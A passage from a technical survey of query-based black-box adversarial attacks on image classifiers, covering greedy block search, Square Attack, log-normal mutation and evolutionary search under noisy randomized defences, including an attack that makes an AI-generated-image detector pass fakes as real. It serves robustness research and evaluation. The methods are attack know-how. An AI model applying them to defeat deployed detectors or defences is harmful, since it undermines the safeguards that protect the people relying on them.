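Reducing the number of values before choosing from the table is usually worthwhile. On Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, full CMA-ES with 7,500 values needed a median of 4,692 queries for a targeted attack, compared with 11,081 for GenAttack with 27,648 values. The two tests used different images and implementations, so the reduction may not explain the whole gap.

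If each classifier query takes seconds, as it can with diffusion purification, the time CMA-ES spends on its covariance matrix is a small part of the total. CMA-ES and GenAttack can also send a whole generation to the classifier as one batch, while the (1+1) strategy must evaluate each candidate before it can create the next.

For a randomized classifier, the counts in the table are best read as numbers of candidates, not evaluations. If each candidate needs 32 repeats, a budget of 10,000 evaluations covers only 312 candidates. Even without noise, full CMA-ES needed 259 candidates to reach half of its untargeted successes on Inception-v3, so little of the budget would remain for the harder images.

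## Discrete and random local search

When repeated queries leave enough budget to test only a few hundred candidates, an attacker can hardly learn a precise value for every pixel. Discrete search only has to choose signs, because it changes each pixel value, or each block of values, by either +ε or −ε. It finds these signs by trial and error, whereas FGSM computes them from the gradient.

### Why the search can stay at the corners

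FGSM treats the loss near the image as linear and maximises it within the size limit. This is a linear programme whose constraints form a box, so at least one corner of the box attains the maximum, and FGSM picks such a corner. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) uses this argument to justify searching only the corners when the gradient is unavailable.

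A deep network's loss isn't linear, so its maximum may lie inside the box. To see where strong perturbations lie, Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The perturbation ended at +ε or −ε for most pixel values, and results on ImageNet were similar. This doesn't prove that the best perturbation is at a corner, but the attacker only needs a corner that produces a wrong label.

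There are too many corners to test them all, so the attacker starts at one, flips the signs of a group of values, and keeps the change if it helps.

### Greedy search over blocks

Moon and colleagues describe a corner by the set S of values that move up by ε, with all others moving down. F(S) is the loss at that corner. The marginal gain of value i is

F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S),

the change in loss when i switches from −ε to +ε.

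In the three-input example, the search starts with S empty, which gives s = 0.5. Switching the first input gives s = 0.9, switching the second gives −0.1 and switching the third gives 0.7. Only the second switch lowers s, so the search adds that input to S and reaches the FGSM perturbation after four queries. In a linear model, the gain from switching one input doesn't depend on the others, so one pass over the inputs always finds the best corner.

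In a deep network, the gain of one value depends on which others have already switched. A plain greedy search would have to measure every remaining gain again after each addition. Moon and colleagues save queries by working with blocks and re-measuring only the most promising one:

1. Divide the image into square blocks, separately for each colour, and start with S empty.
2. Measure the gain of every block outside S and sort the blocks by gain.
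3. Measure the top block again. If its new gain is positive and still the highest on the list, add the block to S. If another block now has a higher recorded gain, put the top block back in its new place. Repeat until the highest gain is no longer positive.
4. Go through the blocks in S in the same way, removing those whose removal raises the loss.
5. Split each block into four, keep the signs and return to step 2.

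The attack stops when the classifier's label is wrong or the budget runs out. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it starts with an 8 by 8 grid of blocks in each of three colour channels, 192 blocks in total, and processes them in batches of 64.

Suppose three blocks have recorded gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The search adds the first and measures the second again. If the second block's gain has dropped to 0.5, it is still above 0.4, so the search adds it without measuring the third again. This shortcut is safe if gains can only shrink as the set S of added blocks grows, a property called submodularity, because the third block's true gain then can't be above 0.4.

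Moon and colleagues show by counterexample that the loss is not submodular. Their classifier has two inputs, both at zero, with weights of −1, ε = 1 and the logistic loss. Switching the second input from −1 to 1 raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is still at −1, but by 1.43 if the first has already switched. The search could therefore leave a block at the bottom of the list after its gain has grown.

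A local search run to convergence provably reaches at least a third of the best possible loss if the loss F is submodular and never negative. For other functions, the bound has a correction term that can grow with the square of the number of blocks. The guarantee also doesn't cover the attack itself, which makes only one adding pass and one removing pass at each block size. An experiment on 100 CIFAR-10 images gives more useful evidence. Greedy addition alone reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and the full local search did slightly better.

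Moon and colleagues compared the attack with NES and with the "bandits" attack, a gradient estimator that uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels and between successive gradients. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Test and query limit | Greedy block search | Bandits | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 8/255, 20,000 | 48.0% (1,261) | 38.6% (1,877) | 29.5% (2,872) |
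| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01, 10,000 | 81.3% (2,141) | 72.4% (2,318) | 48.2% (3,598) |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05, 10,000 | 98.5% (722) | 94.9% (1,030) | 80.3% (1,660) |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05, 100,000 | 99.9% (7,485) | 92.3% (26,421) | 99.7% (16,284) |

Leaving out failed attacks understates greedy search's advantage in the untargeted tests. On the ImageNet images that NES attacked successfully at ε = 0.05, greedy search needed 376 queries on average, bandits 603 and NES 1,660.

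Greedy search took a median of 237 queries in that test, not much more than the 192 needed to measure every coarse block once. Many successful attacks must have ended before the search reached fine detail. The attack also has only one setting, the initial block size, while Moon and colleagues retuned both gradient estimators for each ε.

On CIFAR-10, greedy search did slightly better than white-box PGD, which succeeded on 47.2% of images. However, PGD ran for only 20 steps, as it did in Meunier and colleagues' test.

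### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, in *Square Attack* (2020), dropped the fixed grid and the sorted list. Their attack keeps one perturbed image and proposes one random change per query:

1. Start with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, of +ε or −ε in each colour.
2. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at random.
3. For each colour, draw +2ε or −2ε and add it to every value in the square. Clip the result to the allowed perturbation size and the pixel range.
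4. Query the classifier, and keep the change if it lowers the margin between the true label and its closest rival.
5. Stop when the label is wrong or the budget runs out.

A step of 2ε is just large enough to move a perturbation from one end of its range to the other. With ε = 0.05, a draw of +0.10 moves a perturbation of −0.05 to +0.05. The same draw would move a perturbation of +0.05 to +0.15, which clipping returns to +0.05. After clipping, the perturbation to each colour has the same sign throughout the square.

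The square initially covers 5% of the image, so on a 224-by-224 image its side is 50 pixels. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves the area at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and the last squares are three pixels wide. The attacker rescales the schedule for other budgets.

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by how image networks process pixels. The first layer usually applies small square filters at every position, and a change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. A 6-by-6 square contains 16 positions for a 3-by-3 filter, while a 4-by-9 rectangle of the same area contains 14 and a 2-by-18 strip contains none. They prove that, for a fixed number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most filter positions. The argument only concerns the largest possible change in the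 first layer, but an experiment on ResNet-50 supports it. All versions below fooled the network on every one of 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05.

| Change proposed at each query | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one sign per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Square, one sign per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Rectangle, one sign per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
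| Square, independent sign for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | Stripes | 401 | 48 |

Keeping the changed pixels together makes the most difference. The stripes matter mainly for easy images, where they halve the median number of queries. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on most images.

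For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05 with up to 10,000 queries, the comparison with other attacks was:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Greedy block search | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| Bandits | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, flips the signs of whole regions and then divides the regions. The figures for greedy search come from a test by Moon and colleagues, which used a separately trained copy of Inception-v3. The bandits attack succeeded 94.9% of the time in that test and 96.6% in this comparison, which gives an idea of how much such differences matter. Square Attack's lead in queries is too large for them to explain.

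Square Attack can also find weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. Logit squeezing is a training method that penalises large output scores and adds no randomness at test time. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, one run of PGD at ε = 16/255 reduced accuracy to 27.0%. The best of 100 PGD runs from different starting points reduced it to 1.7%, and a single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 7.2%. PGD could still use the gradients, but following them often left it stuck before it found an adversarial example. On two standard adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, Square Attack came within 0.12 points of the best known white-box attack on one and beat it by 0.75 points on the other. These tests used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, for a maximum of one million queries per image.

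Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, provided that the loss is smooth and the search has no size limit. The proof requires each proposal to have, on average, some effect along any possible gradient. Squares with one sign per colour don't satisfy this, because if the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, the effects cancel within any square with an even side length. The guarantee applies to the version with independent signs, which needed about twice as many queries on average.

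Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a standard collection of robustness tests, as *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes. *RobustBlack* (2024) cautions that Square Attack's performance varies between networks and that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, random search and gradient estimation are still the two common approaches to score-based attacks, and some defences now target the accept-or-reject step of random search.

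### The log-normal algorithm

Square Attack reduces the size of its changes on a fixed schedule, whereas the log-normal algorithm adjusts how many values it changes as the search proceeds. Thomas Bäck and Martin Schütz introduced this kind of mutation for binary variables in the mid-1990s. *Log-normal Mutations and their Use in Detecting Surreptitious Fake Images* (Labiad, Bäck and colleagues, 2024) extended it to variables with any range and used it for adversarial attacks.

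The algorithm is a (1+λ) search, which means that one parent produces λ children in each generation. The standard version has λ = 12 and a starting mutation rate of p = 0.2:

1. Choose a random starting point x and evaluate it.
2. For each child, draw a standard normal number q and compute the child's own mutation rate, p' = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)·exp(γq)), with γ = 0.22.
3. Draw the number of variables to change from a binomial distribution with n variables and probability p', repeating the draw if it gives zero.
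4. Choose that many variables at random and replace each with a new random value from its range.
5. Evaluate all the children. The best child's rate becomes the new p. The child itself replaces x if its loss is at least as good.

With p = 0.2, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 4. A draw of q = 1 multiplies it by exp(0.22) = 1.246, which gives 4.98 and a new rate of 1/5.98 = 0.167. A draw of q = −1 multiplies it by 0.803, which gives 3.21 and a new rate of 1/4.21 = 0.238. In a problem with 1,000 variables, the first child would change about 167 of them and the second about 238. If the second child has the better loss, the next generation starts from p = 0.238, even if that child is worse than the parent and the search discards it.

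Without selection, each draw is equally likely to raise or lower the rate. Selection can change it quickly. If the child with the lowest rate is always selected, the rate p falls from 0.2 to 0.001 in about 15 generations, or fewer than 200 queries. A budget of 10,000 queries allows about 830 generations.

The printed pseudocode mistakenly selects the child with the largest loss, although in the text the loss is to be minimised.

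### Sign and blur modifiers

The basic algorithm draws each new value from the whole range between −ε and ε, so most of its values are well short of the limit. Labiad and colleagues added a sign modifier, which replaces the loss of a candidate z by

loss(ε·sign(z)).

The optimiser still works with continuous values, but the classifier only receives corners of the box, so mutating a value has no effect unless its sign changes. A new random value has the same sign as the old one half of the time, so at a mutation rate of 0.2 only about 10% of the signs change.

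The blur modifier smooths z before taking its sign:

loss(ε·sign(blur(z))).

The row of values (0.02, −0.01, 0.015, −0.025) has alternating signs. Averaging each value with its immediate neighbours gives about (0.005, 0.008, −0.007, −0.005), with signs (+, +, −, −). The actual modifier uses a Gaussian blur, but the effect is similar. Neighbouring pixels tend to receive the same sign, as with tiling, but the patches have no fixed edges.

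The width of the blur is uncertain because Labiad and colleagues give its standard deviation as 3/8 in the main text and as one eighth of the image width in the appendix. If 3/8 is in pixels, the blur barely changes the signs. One eighth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide image is 28 pixels.

The search also applies smoothing every nine iterations. It copies its current best candidate, giving each value in the copy a 25% chance of being replaced by the average of its neighbourhood. The copy becomes the new best candidate if it has a lower loss.

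### A test on a detector of AI-generated images

Labiad and colleagues attacked a published detector that estimates the probability that an image is AI-generated, trying to make it accept AI-generated images as real. They used 5,000 such images from three generators and counted only those that the detector had recognised as AI-generated before the attack. Each attack was allowed 10,000 queries, with ε = 0.03.

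| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Log-normal | 82.0% |
| Log-normal with periodic smoothing | 64.6% |
| Periodic smoothing and sign | 94.1% |
| Periodic smoothing, sign and blur | 91.0% |
| 120 children and sign | 99.1% |
| 120 children, sign and blur | 99.2% |
| Square Attack | 100% |

The sign modifier raised the success rate by almost 30 points with the other settings unchanged, which is further evidence that the corners are a good place to search. Periodic smoothing without the sign modifier made the attack worse, probably because averaging pulls values away from the limit. The blur modifier had little effect. The best versions also used 120 children per generation but left out periodic smoothing, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated from the table.

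Square Attack had the highest success rate, but its perturbations were easier to detect. Labiad and colleagues trained a second network to recognise images that Square Attack had altered. The network missed fewer than 1% of them, even at perturbation sizes and budgets not seen in training, but it missed 79.5% of 1,000 images altered by the log-normal algorithm with periodic smoothing, sign and blur. They attribute the difference to the distinctive stripes that Square Attack starts with, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stripes from that of the squares.

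Training a new network on images from one log-normal variant largely solved the problem. The network missed between 0.4% and 5.4% of attacks by that variant and three others, and 11.7% by the variant with periodic smoothing alone. It wrongly flagged 4.1% of unaltered images. In the journal version of the study, *Lognormal Mutations and Their Use in Detecting Surreptitious Fake Images*, Teytaud, Zameshina and colleagues (2025) trained more general networks to recognise several families of attack, including Square Attack, generic optimisers and attacks that make no queries. Because a network trained to recognise one attack may miss another, an evaluator whose target screens its inputs should try more than one kind of search.

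These results do not show that the log-normal algorithm works against a randomized classifier, because the detector was deterministic. Labiad and colleagues state that the default algorithm does poorly on noisy problems, although a variant that re-tests earlier candidates does better. They considered noise irrelevant to their test, but it is the main difficulty in attacking a randomized defence.

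### When discrete search is the better choice

Labiad and colleagues conclude that discrete methods are useful when the attacker has few queries per variable and can't expect high precision, but that continuous methods that refine a solution locally are better with larger budgets. They base this on Nevergrad, an open-source collection of optimisers and test problems. The log-normal algorithm beat Nevergrad's automatic algorithm selector on 17 of 41 sets of problems, including several with many misleading local optima. It did worse on problems where a continuous method can converge on a precise solution.

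Meunier and colleagues' comparison of encodings fits this pattern. Searching the corners saved queries in their untargeted attacks, which had a budget of 1.3 queries per value, but lowered the success rate of their targeted attacks, which had 13 per value.

However, targeted attacks can succeed when they search only corners. Moon and colleagues did this with the same ε and query limit, and succeeded on 99.9% of images. Their search could divide its blocks further, while Meunier and colleagues used a fixed grid and optimised the probability of each sign. Either or both differences may explain the gap. Even with perturbations as small as ε = 0.01, greedy block search did about as well as full CMA-ES with continuous values.

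The corner argument fails under an L2 limit. A network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs, so a perturbation of L2 size 2.0 that changes every input equally changes each by only 0.07. A network trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3 will usually still classify the digit correctly. Changing 16 pixels by 0.5 each has the same L2 size but exceeds 0.3 at those pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both approaches on such a network. SignHunter, which tries only equal changes, left accuracy at 95.9%, while the L2 version of Square Attack, which can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels, reduced it to 16.7%.

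## Searching when every answer is noisy

Greedy block search, Square Attack, GenAttack and CMA-ES all decide which candidates to keep by comparing scores. When the classifier is randomized, each score is partly random, so any of these gradient-free attacks can keep the wrong candidate.

### How often the worse candidate wins

Suppose that higher fitness is better, and that each evaluation returns a candidate's true fitness plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Candidate A is better than candidate B by Δ. The attacker evaluates each of them n times and keeps the one with the higher average. Each average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between them has variance 2σ²/n, and the worse candidate wins with probability

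e = Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2)).

Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search*, base their analysis on the case n = 1. The table uses Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5, a budget of 10,000 evaluations and a population of six.

| Repeats (n) | Worse candidate wins | Generations within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 1,666 |
| 10 | 33% | 166 |
| 32 | 21% | 52 |
| 100 | 8% | 16 |

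Selection is little better than chance when each candidate is evaluated only once. Evaluating each one 100 times makes selection fairly reliable but leaves only 16 generations, which is rarely enough to search over thousands of pixel values.

Which end of the table is better depends on how often a mutation helps. Take a search that compares one parent with one child, evaluates both n times and keeps the higher average. Suppose that a share f of mutations raise the true fitness by Δ and the rest lower it by Δ. The search accepts a helpful child with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so the expected change per comparison is

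f(1 − e)Δ − (1 − f)eΔ = (f − e)Δ.

The search moves forward only if its error rate is below the share of helpful mutations.

If half of all mutations help, single evaluations are the best use of the budget. They allow 5,000 comparisons and an expected gain of about 280Δ, compared with 45Δ for 32 repeats. Each move is unreliable, but progress over many moves is reliable, as in PGD with one draw per step. If only one mutation in ten helps, a search with single evaluations loses 0.34Δ per comparison on average, and one with 32 repeats also loses on average. Breaking even takes 83 repeats. The best choice is about 170, which gains only about 2Δ over the whole budget. Without noise, the same search would gain about 1,000Δ, because it would need only one evaluation per comparison.

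Real mutations differ in their effects, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Making larger changes can reduce the number of repeats needed. For a given error rate, that number is proportional to (σ/Δ)², so a mutation with twice the effect needs a quarter of the repeats. Changing large blocks by the full ±ε therefore saves evaluations as well as reducing the number of values to search. This works while large changes still have a reasonable chance of helping, but that chance tends to fall late in the search.

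Noise can also disrupt step-size control. In the example with one helpful mutation in ten, a search with single evaluations accepts about 45% of children. The one-fifth rule of the (1+1) evolution strategy counts these as successes and enlarges the steps, at first by about 25% per round, although most of the accepted children are worse than their parents.

### The elite trap

Re-evaluating the parent for each comparison takes twice as many evaluations as storing its score, and is unnecessary when the classifier is deterministic. But with a randomized classifier, a stored score can stop the search from progressing.

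Suppose six candidates have the same true fitness and the attacker evaluates each once. The highest score is on average 1.27σ above the true fitness, or 0.63 when σ = 0.5. If the algorithm stores this score for its elite candidate, a new candidate that is truly better by 0.1 replaces it only when the noise in its score exceeds 0.53, which happens 14% of the time. A candidate that is no better than the elite replaces it 10% of the time, so the comparison hardly distinguishes between them.

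The search becomes more likely to get stuck as it goes on, because each accepted score has to beat the previous record. After 1,000 evaluations of equally good candidates, the record is on average 3.2σ above the true fitness, and a candidate that is better by 0.1 beats such a record about once in 850 tries. Square Attack is vulnerable to this because it makes one query per proposal and compares the result with a stored margin. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 32 repeats, the best of six equal candidates still scores 0.11 above its true fitness, which is more than the 0.1 improvement the search is meant to detect.

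The same problem appears in other uses of evolutionary search. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary algorithm that designed pipelines of small language models for writing code and scored each design on a single run. When the designs were run five more times, their scores fell by 5–7%, and the best design on the repeated runs did not come from the search with the highest reported fitness. The paper concludes that single runs select "lucky genomes" and recommends averaging three to five runs.

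The obvious remedy is to re-evaluate the elite in every generation, as GenAttack's released code already does. With a population of six, this takes six evaluations per generation instead of five, or 20% more. However, the elite can then lose its place through bad luck. If its true score is 0.1 higher than that of five rivals who all share the same true score, single evaluations give it the highest measured score in only 21% of generations, compared with 17% if the choice were random. This rises to 49% with 32 repeats and 76% with 100.

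A better version averages all of the elite's scores, old and new. If a candidate's first score was too high by 0.63, that error adds only about 0.06 to its average after nine more evaluations. Averaging needs no more evaluations than replacing the old score, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer the candidate survives.

Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, argue that rescoring can be harmful. They analysed a (1+1) evolutionary algorithm on LeadingOnes, a test problem that scores a bit string by the number of ones before its first zero. The noise flips random bits just before each evaluation. On strings of d bits, the algorithm needs more than polynomial time if it rescores its parent and the noise rate exceeds roughly log(d)/d². Without rescoring, its expected time stays proportional to d², even if a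 constant share of evaluations are wrong.

Their experiments show the same contrast. On 512-bit strings, with an average of one bit flipped per evaluation, the algorithm without rescoring found the optimum in all 128 runs. With rescoring, the best solutions it found within the time limit averaged less than 10% of the maximum fitness.

Rescoring adds another kind of error, because a good parent can receive a bad score and lose to a worse child. This error does the most damage when most mutations are harmful, as the formula (f − e)Δ also shows. An inflated score does limited harm on LeadingOnes, because a string with that true score is usually only a small mutation away.

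That second point may not hold for a classifier. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so a lucky score can exceed the true fitness of every allowed perturbation. If a defence randomizes the input, each score belongs to a real image, the one the defence produced on that draw. But this image may be outside the size limit, and the defence would change it again if the attacker submitted it. The result is therefore a weak argument for keeping lucky scores, but a better one against rescoring the elite with too few repeats, which can turn a stuck search into one that goes backwards.

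### Fixed and adaptive averaging

The simplest remedy is to average a fixed number of repeats, n. The attacker knows the number of queries in advance and can send all the repeats in one batch. To choose n, the attacker can first evaluate the clean image and a few mutated copies about 50 times each. The spread of each image's scores gives σ, and the differences between the averages roughly estimate Δ. An error rate of 5% requires 136 repeats when Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, and 542 when Δ = 0.05 with the same σ.

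A fixed number of repeats, n, is usually too large at the start of a run and too small later. Near a smooth maximum, fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Halving both the distance and the step size therefore divides the difference between candidates by four, and keeping the same error rate takes 16 times as many repeats. *Log-log Convergence for Noisy Optimization* proves that evolution strategies still converge on problems of this kind if the number of repeats grows during the run. The logarithm of the distance to the optimum falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of evaluations, so each halving of the distance multiplies the total number of evaluations by a constant factor. An attacker may not need that many evaluations, because the search can stop once the fooling probability is high enough.

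Adaptive averaging adjusts n during the search. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, compares three such schemes for evolution strategies and CMA-ES. One sets n by how much the candidates' ranks change on re-evaluation. If six candidates rank A, B, C, D, E, F the first time and A, C, B, D, E, F the second, selection is fairly reliable and n can stay the same or fall. But n should rise if the second ranking is E, B, F, A, D, C. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) describes UH-CMA-ES, an established variant that measures uncertainty for the same purpose. The measurement takes extra evaluations, and n can still grow until the budget allows very few generations.

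An evaluator who runs the defence locally can also fix the random seeds and test both candidates under the same draws. A draw that makes the image easy to classify then affects both. In the example above, if the two candidates share 90% of the noise variance, one evaluation of each gives an error rate of 33%, which would otherwise take ten repeats. The seeds should change between generations so that the perturbation doesn't overfit to a small set of draws. A remote attacker can't normally use this method, so the results don't measure what such an attacker could achieve.

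### Racing and bandit rescoring

Racing gives more repeats to the candidates that still have a chance of winning. The attacker evaluates every candidate a few times, drops those that are clearly behind and repeats the process with the rest. For example, the attacker could evaluate six candidates eight times each, the best three another eight times each, and the best two another 16 times each. This takes 48 + 24 + 32 = 104 evaluations, compared with 192 for evaluating all six candidates 32 times, and the two finalists still get 32 repeats each.

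With σ = 0.5, the difference between two averages of eight answers has a standard error of 0.25. A candidate that is worse by 0.7 will nearly always look worse in the first round. One that is worse by 0.1 wins the first comparison about a third of the time, so the race can easily drop the best candidate. Dropping a candidate only when confidence intervals separate it from the leader reduces this risk, but saves few queries when the candidates are similar. Racing therefore works better for searches with large mutations, some of which are clearly bad, than for searches that make small adjustments.

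Bandit methods decide after every evaluation what to evaluate next. The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A common rule ranks each candidate by an optimistic estimate,

average score + σ√(2 ln N / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times the attacker has evaluated candidate i and N is the total for all candidates. Suppose candidate A has an average of 1.00 after 20 evaluations and candidate B has 0.95 after four. With σ = 0.5, their optimistic estimates are 1.28 and 1.58, so B gets the next evaluation. If B's score was mostly luck, its average and its bonus will both fall as the evaluations accumulate.

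Nevergrad offers "optimistic" variants of its optimisers that work in this way. Labiad and colleagues explain that such a variant uses the optimistic estimate to decide which earlier candidate to evaluate again. It creates a new candidate only when the total number of evaluations exceeds a set function of the number of distinct candidates. If that function were the square, 10,000 evaluations would allow about 100 distinct candidates. The documentation page *search types* lists an optimistic version of the (1+1) algorithm and another with a "random" setting for handling noise.

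Labiad and colleagues' benchmarks suggest that this matters more than the choice of mutation. On one noisy set of problems, the standard log-normal algorithm ranked 25th of 39 methods, while Nevergrad's automatic selector ranked third. The standard algorithm also ranked 43rd of 50 on a noisy power-systems benchmark, but its optimistic version did well on noisy problems. None of these problems involved attacking a classifier, and 100 distinct candidates may be too few for a search over thousands of signs. The approach is more promising for choosing the final perturbation from a short list.

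### Larger populations and recombination

An attacker with 192 evaluations can test six candidates 32 times each or 192 candidates once. Testing each candidate once gives poor individual estimates, but a search that combines many candidates doesn't need accurate estimates of each. Suppose each candidate is a random pattern of signs. About half of the 192 add ε to a given pixel value and the rest subtract it. The difference between the average scores of the two halves estimates the effect of that sign, with a standard error of 0.07 from the classifier's noise when σ = 0.5. The same 192 evaluations provide such an estimate for every pixel value at once. The signs at other pixel values add variation too, but this also averages out as the population grows.

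The compact genetic algorithm applies this idea without storing a population. It keeps a probability for each bit, starting at one half, and in every round draws two candidates and compares their evaluations. For each bit where they differ, it moves the probability by 1/K towards the winner's value. With K = 100, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.51 or 0.49. A wrong comparison has little effect, and later ones can correct it. K acts as the population size. Friedrich and colleagues treat the algorithm as a model of recombination because each new candidate mixes the results of all earlier comparisons.

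Friedrich and colleagues compared the compact genetic algorithm with a search that uses only mutation. Their test problem's fitness is the number of ones in a string of d bits, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². This is a good model for attacking a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude, because each correct sign then adds the same amount to the loss. They proved that the mutation-only search can't find the optimum in polynomial time if σ² is at least d³. The compact genetic algorithm can do so for any noise level, provided that its population-size parameter K is large enough.

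The proof supports recombination in principle, but it says little about moderate noise. For d = 7,500, the failure result applies when σ is above about 650,000, which is 87 times the difference between the best and worst possible fitness. The guarantee for the compact algorithm is not practical either. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) gives the bound as proportional to

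Kσ²√d · log(Kd),

where K must itself grow faster than σ²√d · log d. Doubling σ therefore multiplies the bound by about 16. At σ = √d, the bound exceeds d³, or about 400 billion for 7,500 bits. Actual running times may be much shorter, since this is only an upper bound.

Other theoretical results are more encouraging about small populations. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that an algorithm with one parent and a number of children proportional to log d can, despite noise, keep the same order of running time as a simple search without noise. For d = 7,500, the natural logarithm is about 9, so the number of children need not be large, although the result doesn't fix the constant factor. The result may not carry over to Gaussian noise, which changes every score, because the analysis uses noise that flips bits and leaves some evaluations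 exact.

No general formula yet gives the best population size under Gaussian noise. *Runtime Analysis of the $(\mu + 1)$-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) sets up a simple model in which selection uses each candidate's true fitness plus Gaussian noise. It solves only the noise-free case, where the results suggest a population of one is best, and leaves the noisy case to future work.

### Ranks instead of values

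GenAttack's softmax is sensitive to noise because it uses the fitness values themselves. With σ = 0.5 and the default temperature of 0.3, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation too high by chance is 5.3 times as likely to become a parent as it should be. A true advantage of 0.1 multiplies its chances by only 1.4. Averaging 32 repeats reduces the effect of a one-standard-deviation error from a factor of 5.3 to 1.3.

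CMA-ES ranks candidates by score and uses only the ranks, which limits the influence of the extreme scores that a few draws may produce. If one candidate scores 5 and the next best scores 0.3, the update is the same as if they had scored 0.4 and 0.3. Ranking does not change how often noise puts two candidates in the wrong order, so the error formula still applies. CMA-ES also moves its mean towards an average of several good candidates, which reduces the effect of one that ranked first by chance.

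Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, used CMA-ES on a problem with very noisy scores, although the noise came from the images and not from a defence. They looked for a universal perturbation that would fool a classifier on many images, and allowed themselves only one query per image so that a defender wouldn't notice repeated queries of similar images. No two candidates were therefore tested on the same image, and a poor candidate could score well because its images were easy to misclassify.

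Each candidate was a small coloured tile, which the attack repeated across the whole image. To score each candidate, the attack added its tiles to a batch of new images, queried each image once and computed the loss over the batch. CMA-ES then ranked the candidates and updated its distribution as usual. Willmott and colleagues say they chose CMA-ES partly because it uses rankings. They also recommend a larger population than the default when scores vary this much, although this takes more queries per generation and slows convergence.

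The untargeted attacks fooled many ImageNet classifiers on more than 60–70% of images. Targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on more than 20% of images with one query per image. A method that estimates gradients succeeded on over 66% with two queries per image. This method used the same image to compare the loss on both sides of the current perturbation, which cancels much of the variation between images, much like the fixed seeds described above. These experiments show that evolutionary search can make progress without evaluating any input twice, but a universal attack also benefits from averaging over thousands of images, which an attack on one image cannot do.

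Two newer versions of CMA-ES adjust to noise without repeating evaluations. One increases the population when its estimate of the best direction becomes too unreliable. The other takes smaller steps, reducing the learning rate to keep the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates constant. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (2024) reports that this works well on noisy problems without extensive tuning. Smaller steps need more generations, so noise still increases the number of evaluations, but each one tests a new candidate.

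### GenAttack against total variance minimisation

Alzantot and colleagues tested fixed averaging against total variance minimisation, the pixel-dropping defence introduced earlier, with half of the pixels dropped. They used only CIFAR-10 because the defence's reconstruction step is slow.

With 32 evaluations per candidate, the attack obtained the target label three times in a row on 70% of images at ε = 0.15. The median was 5,888 candidates, or 188,416 evaluations. If the code re-evaluated the elite in each generation without counting those evaluations, the true number was about a fifth higher.

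A test against JPEG compression, a defence without randomness, used the same ε and so provides a rough comparison. GenAttack succeeded on 88% of those images with a median of 3,541 queries. Attacking total variance minimisation therefore took only 1.7 times as many candidates but 53 times as many evaluations, mostly because each candidate was evaluated repeatedly. Given this increase, Alzantot and colleagues overstate their case when they describe GenAttack as "impervious" to defences that obscure the gradient.

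Alzantot and colleagues don't report results for other numbers of repeats, so it is unclear whether 32 was necessary. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%, because they had not retrained the network on reconstructed images. The 70% is therefore hard to interpret. A network that misclassifies most reconstructed images may be easy to push towards some wrong label, but its instability could make it harder to obtain one particular label three times in a row. ε = 0.15 is also close to the level at which Carlini and colleagues found most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The experiment shows that a genetic algorithm can succeed despite this kind of noise if it has a large budget, but it is weak evidence about attacks on a well-trained randomized classifier at ε = 8/255.

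### NAttack

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, tested more randomized defences, and without repeating candidates. Their attack searches for a probability distribution whose samples are likely to fool the classifier. In each iteration it does the following:

1. Draw 300 Gaussian vectors around the current mean.
2. Turn each vector into an image within the allowed perturbation size, using a tanh function and clipping.
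3. Query the classifier with each image and compute a loss based on the margin, which is lower for more successful images.
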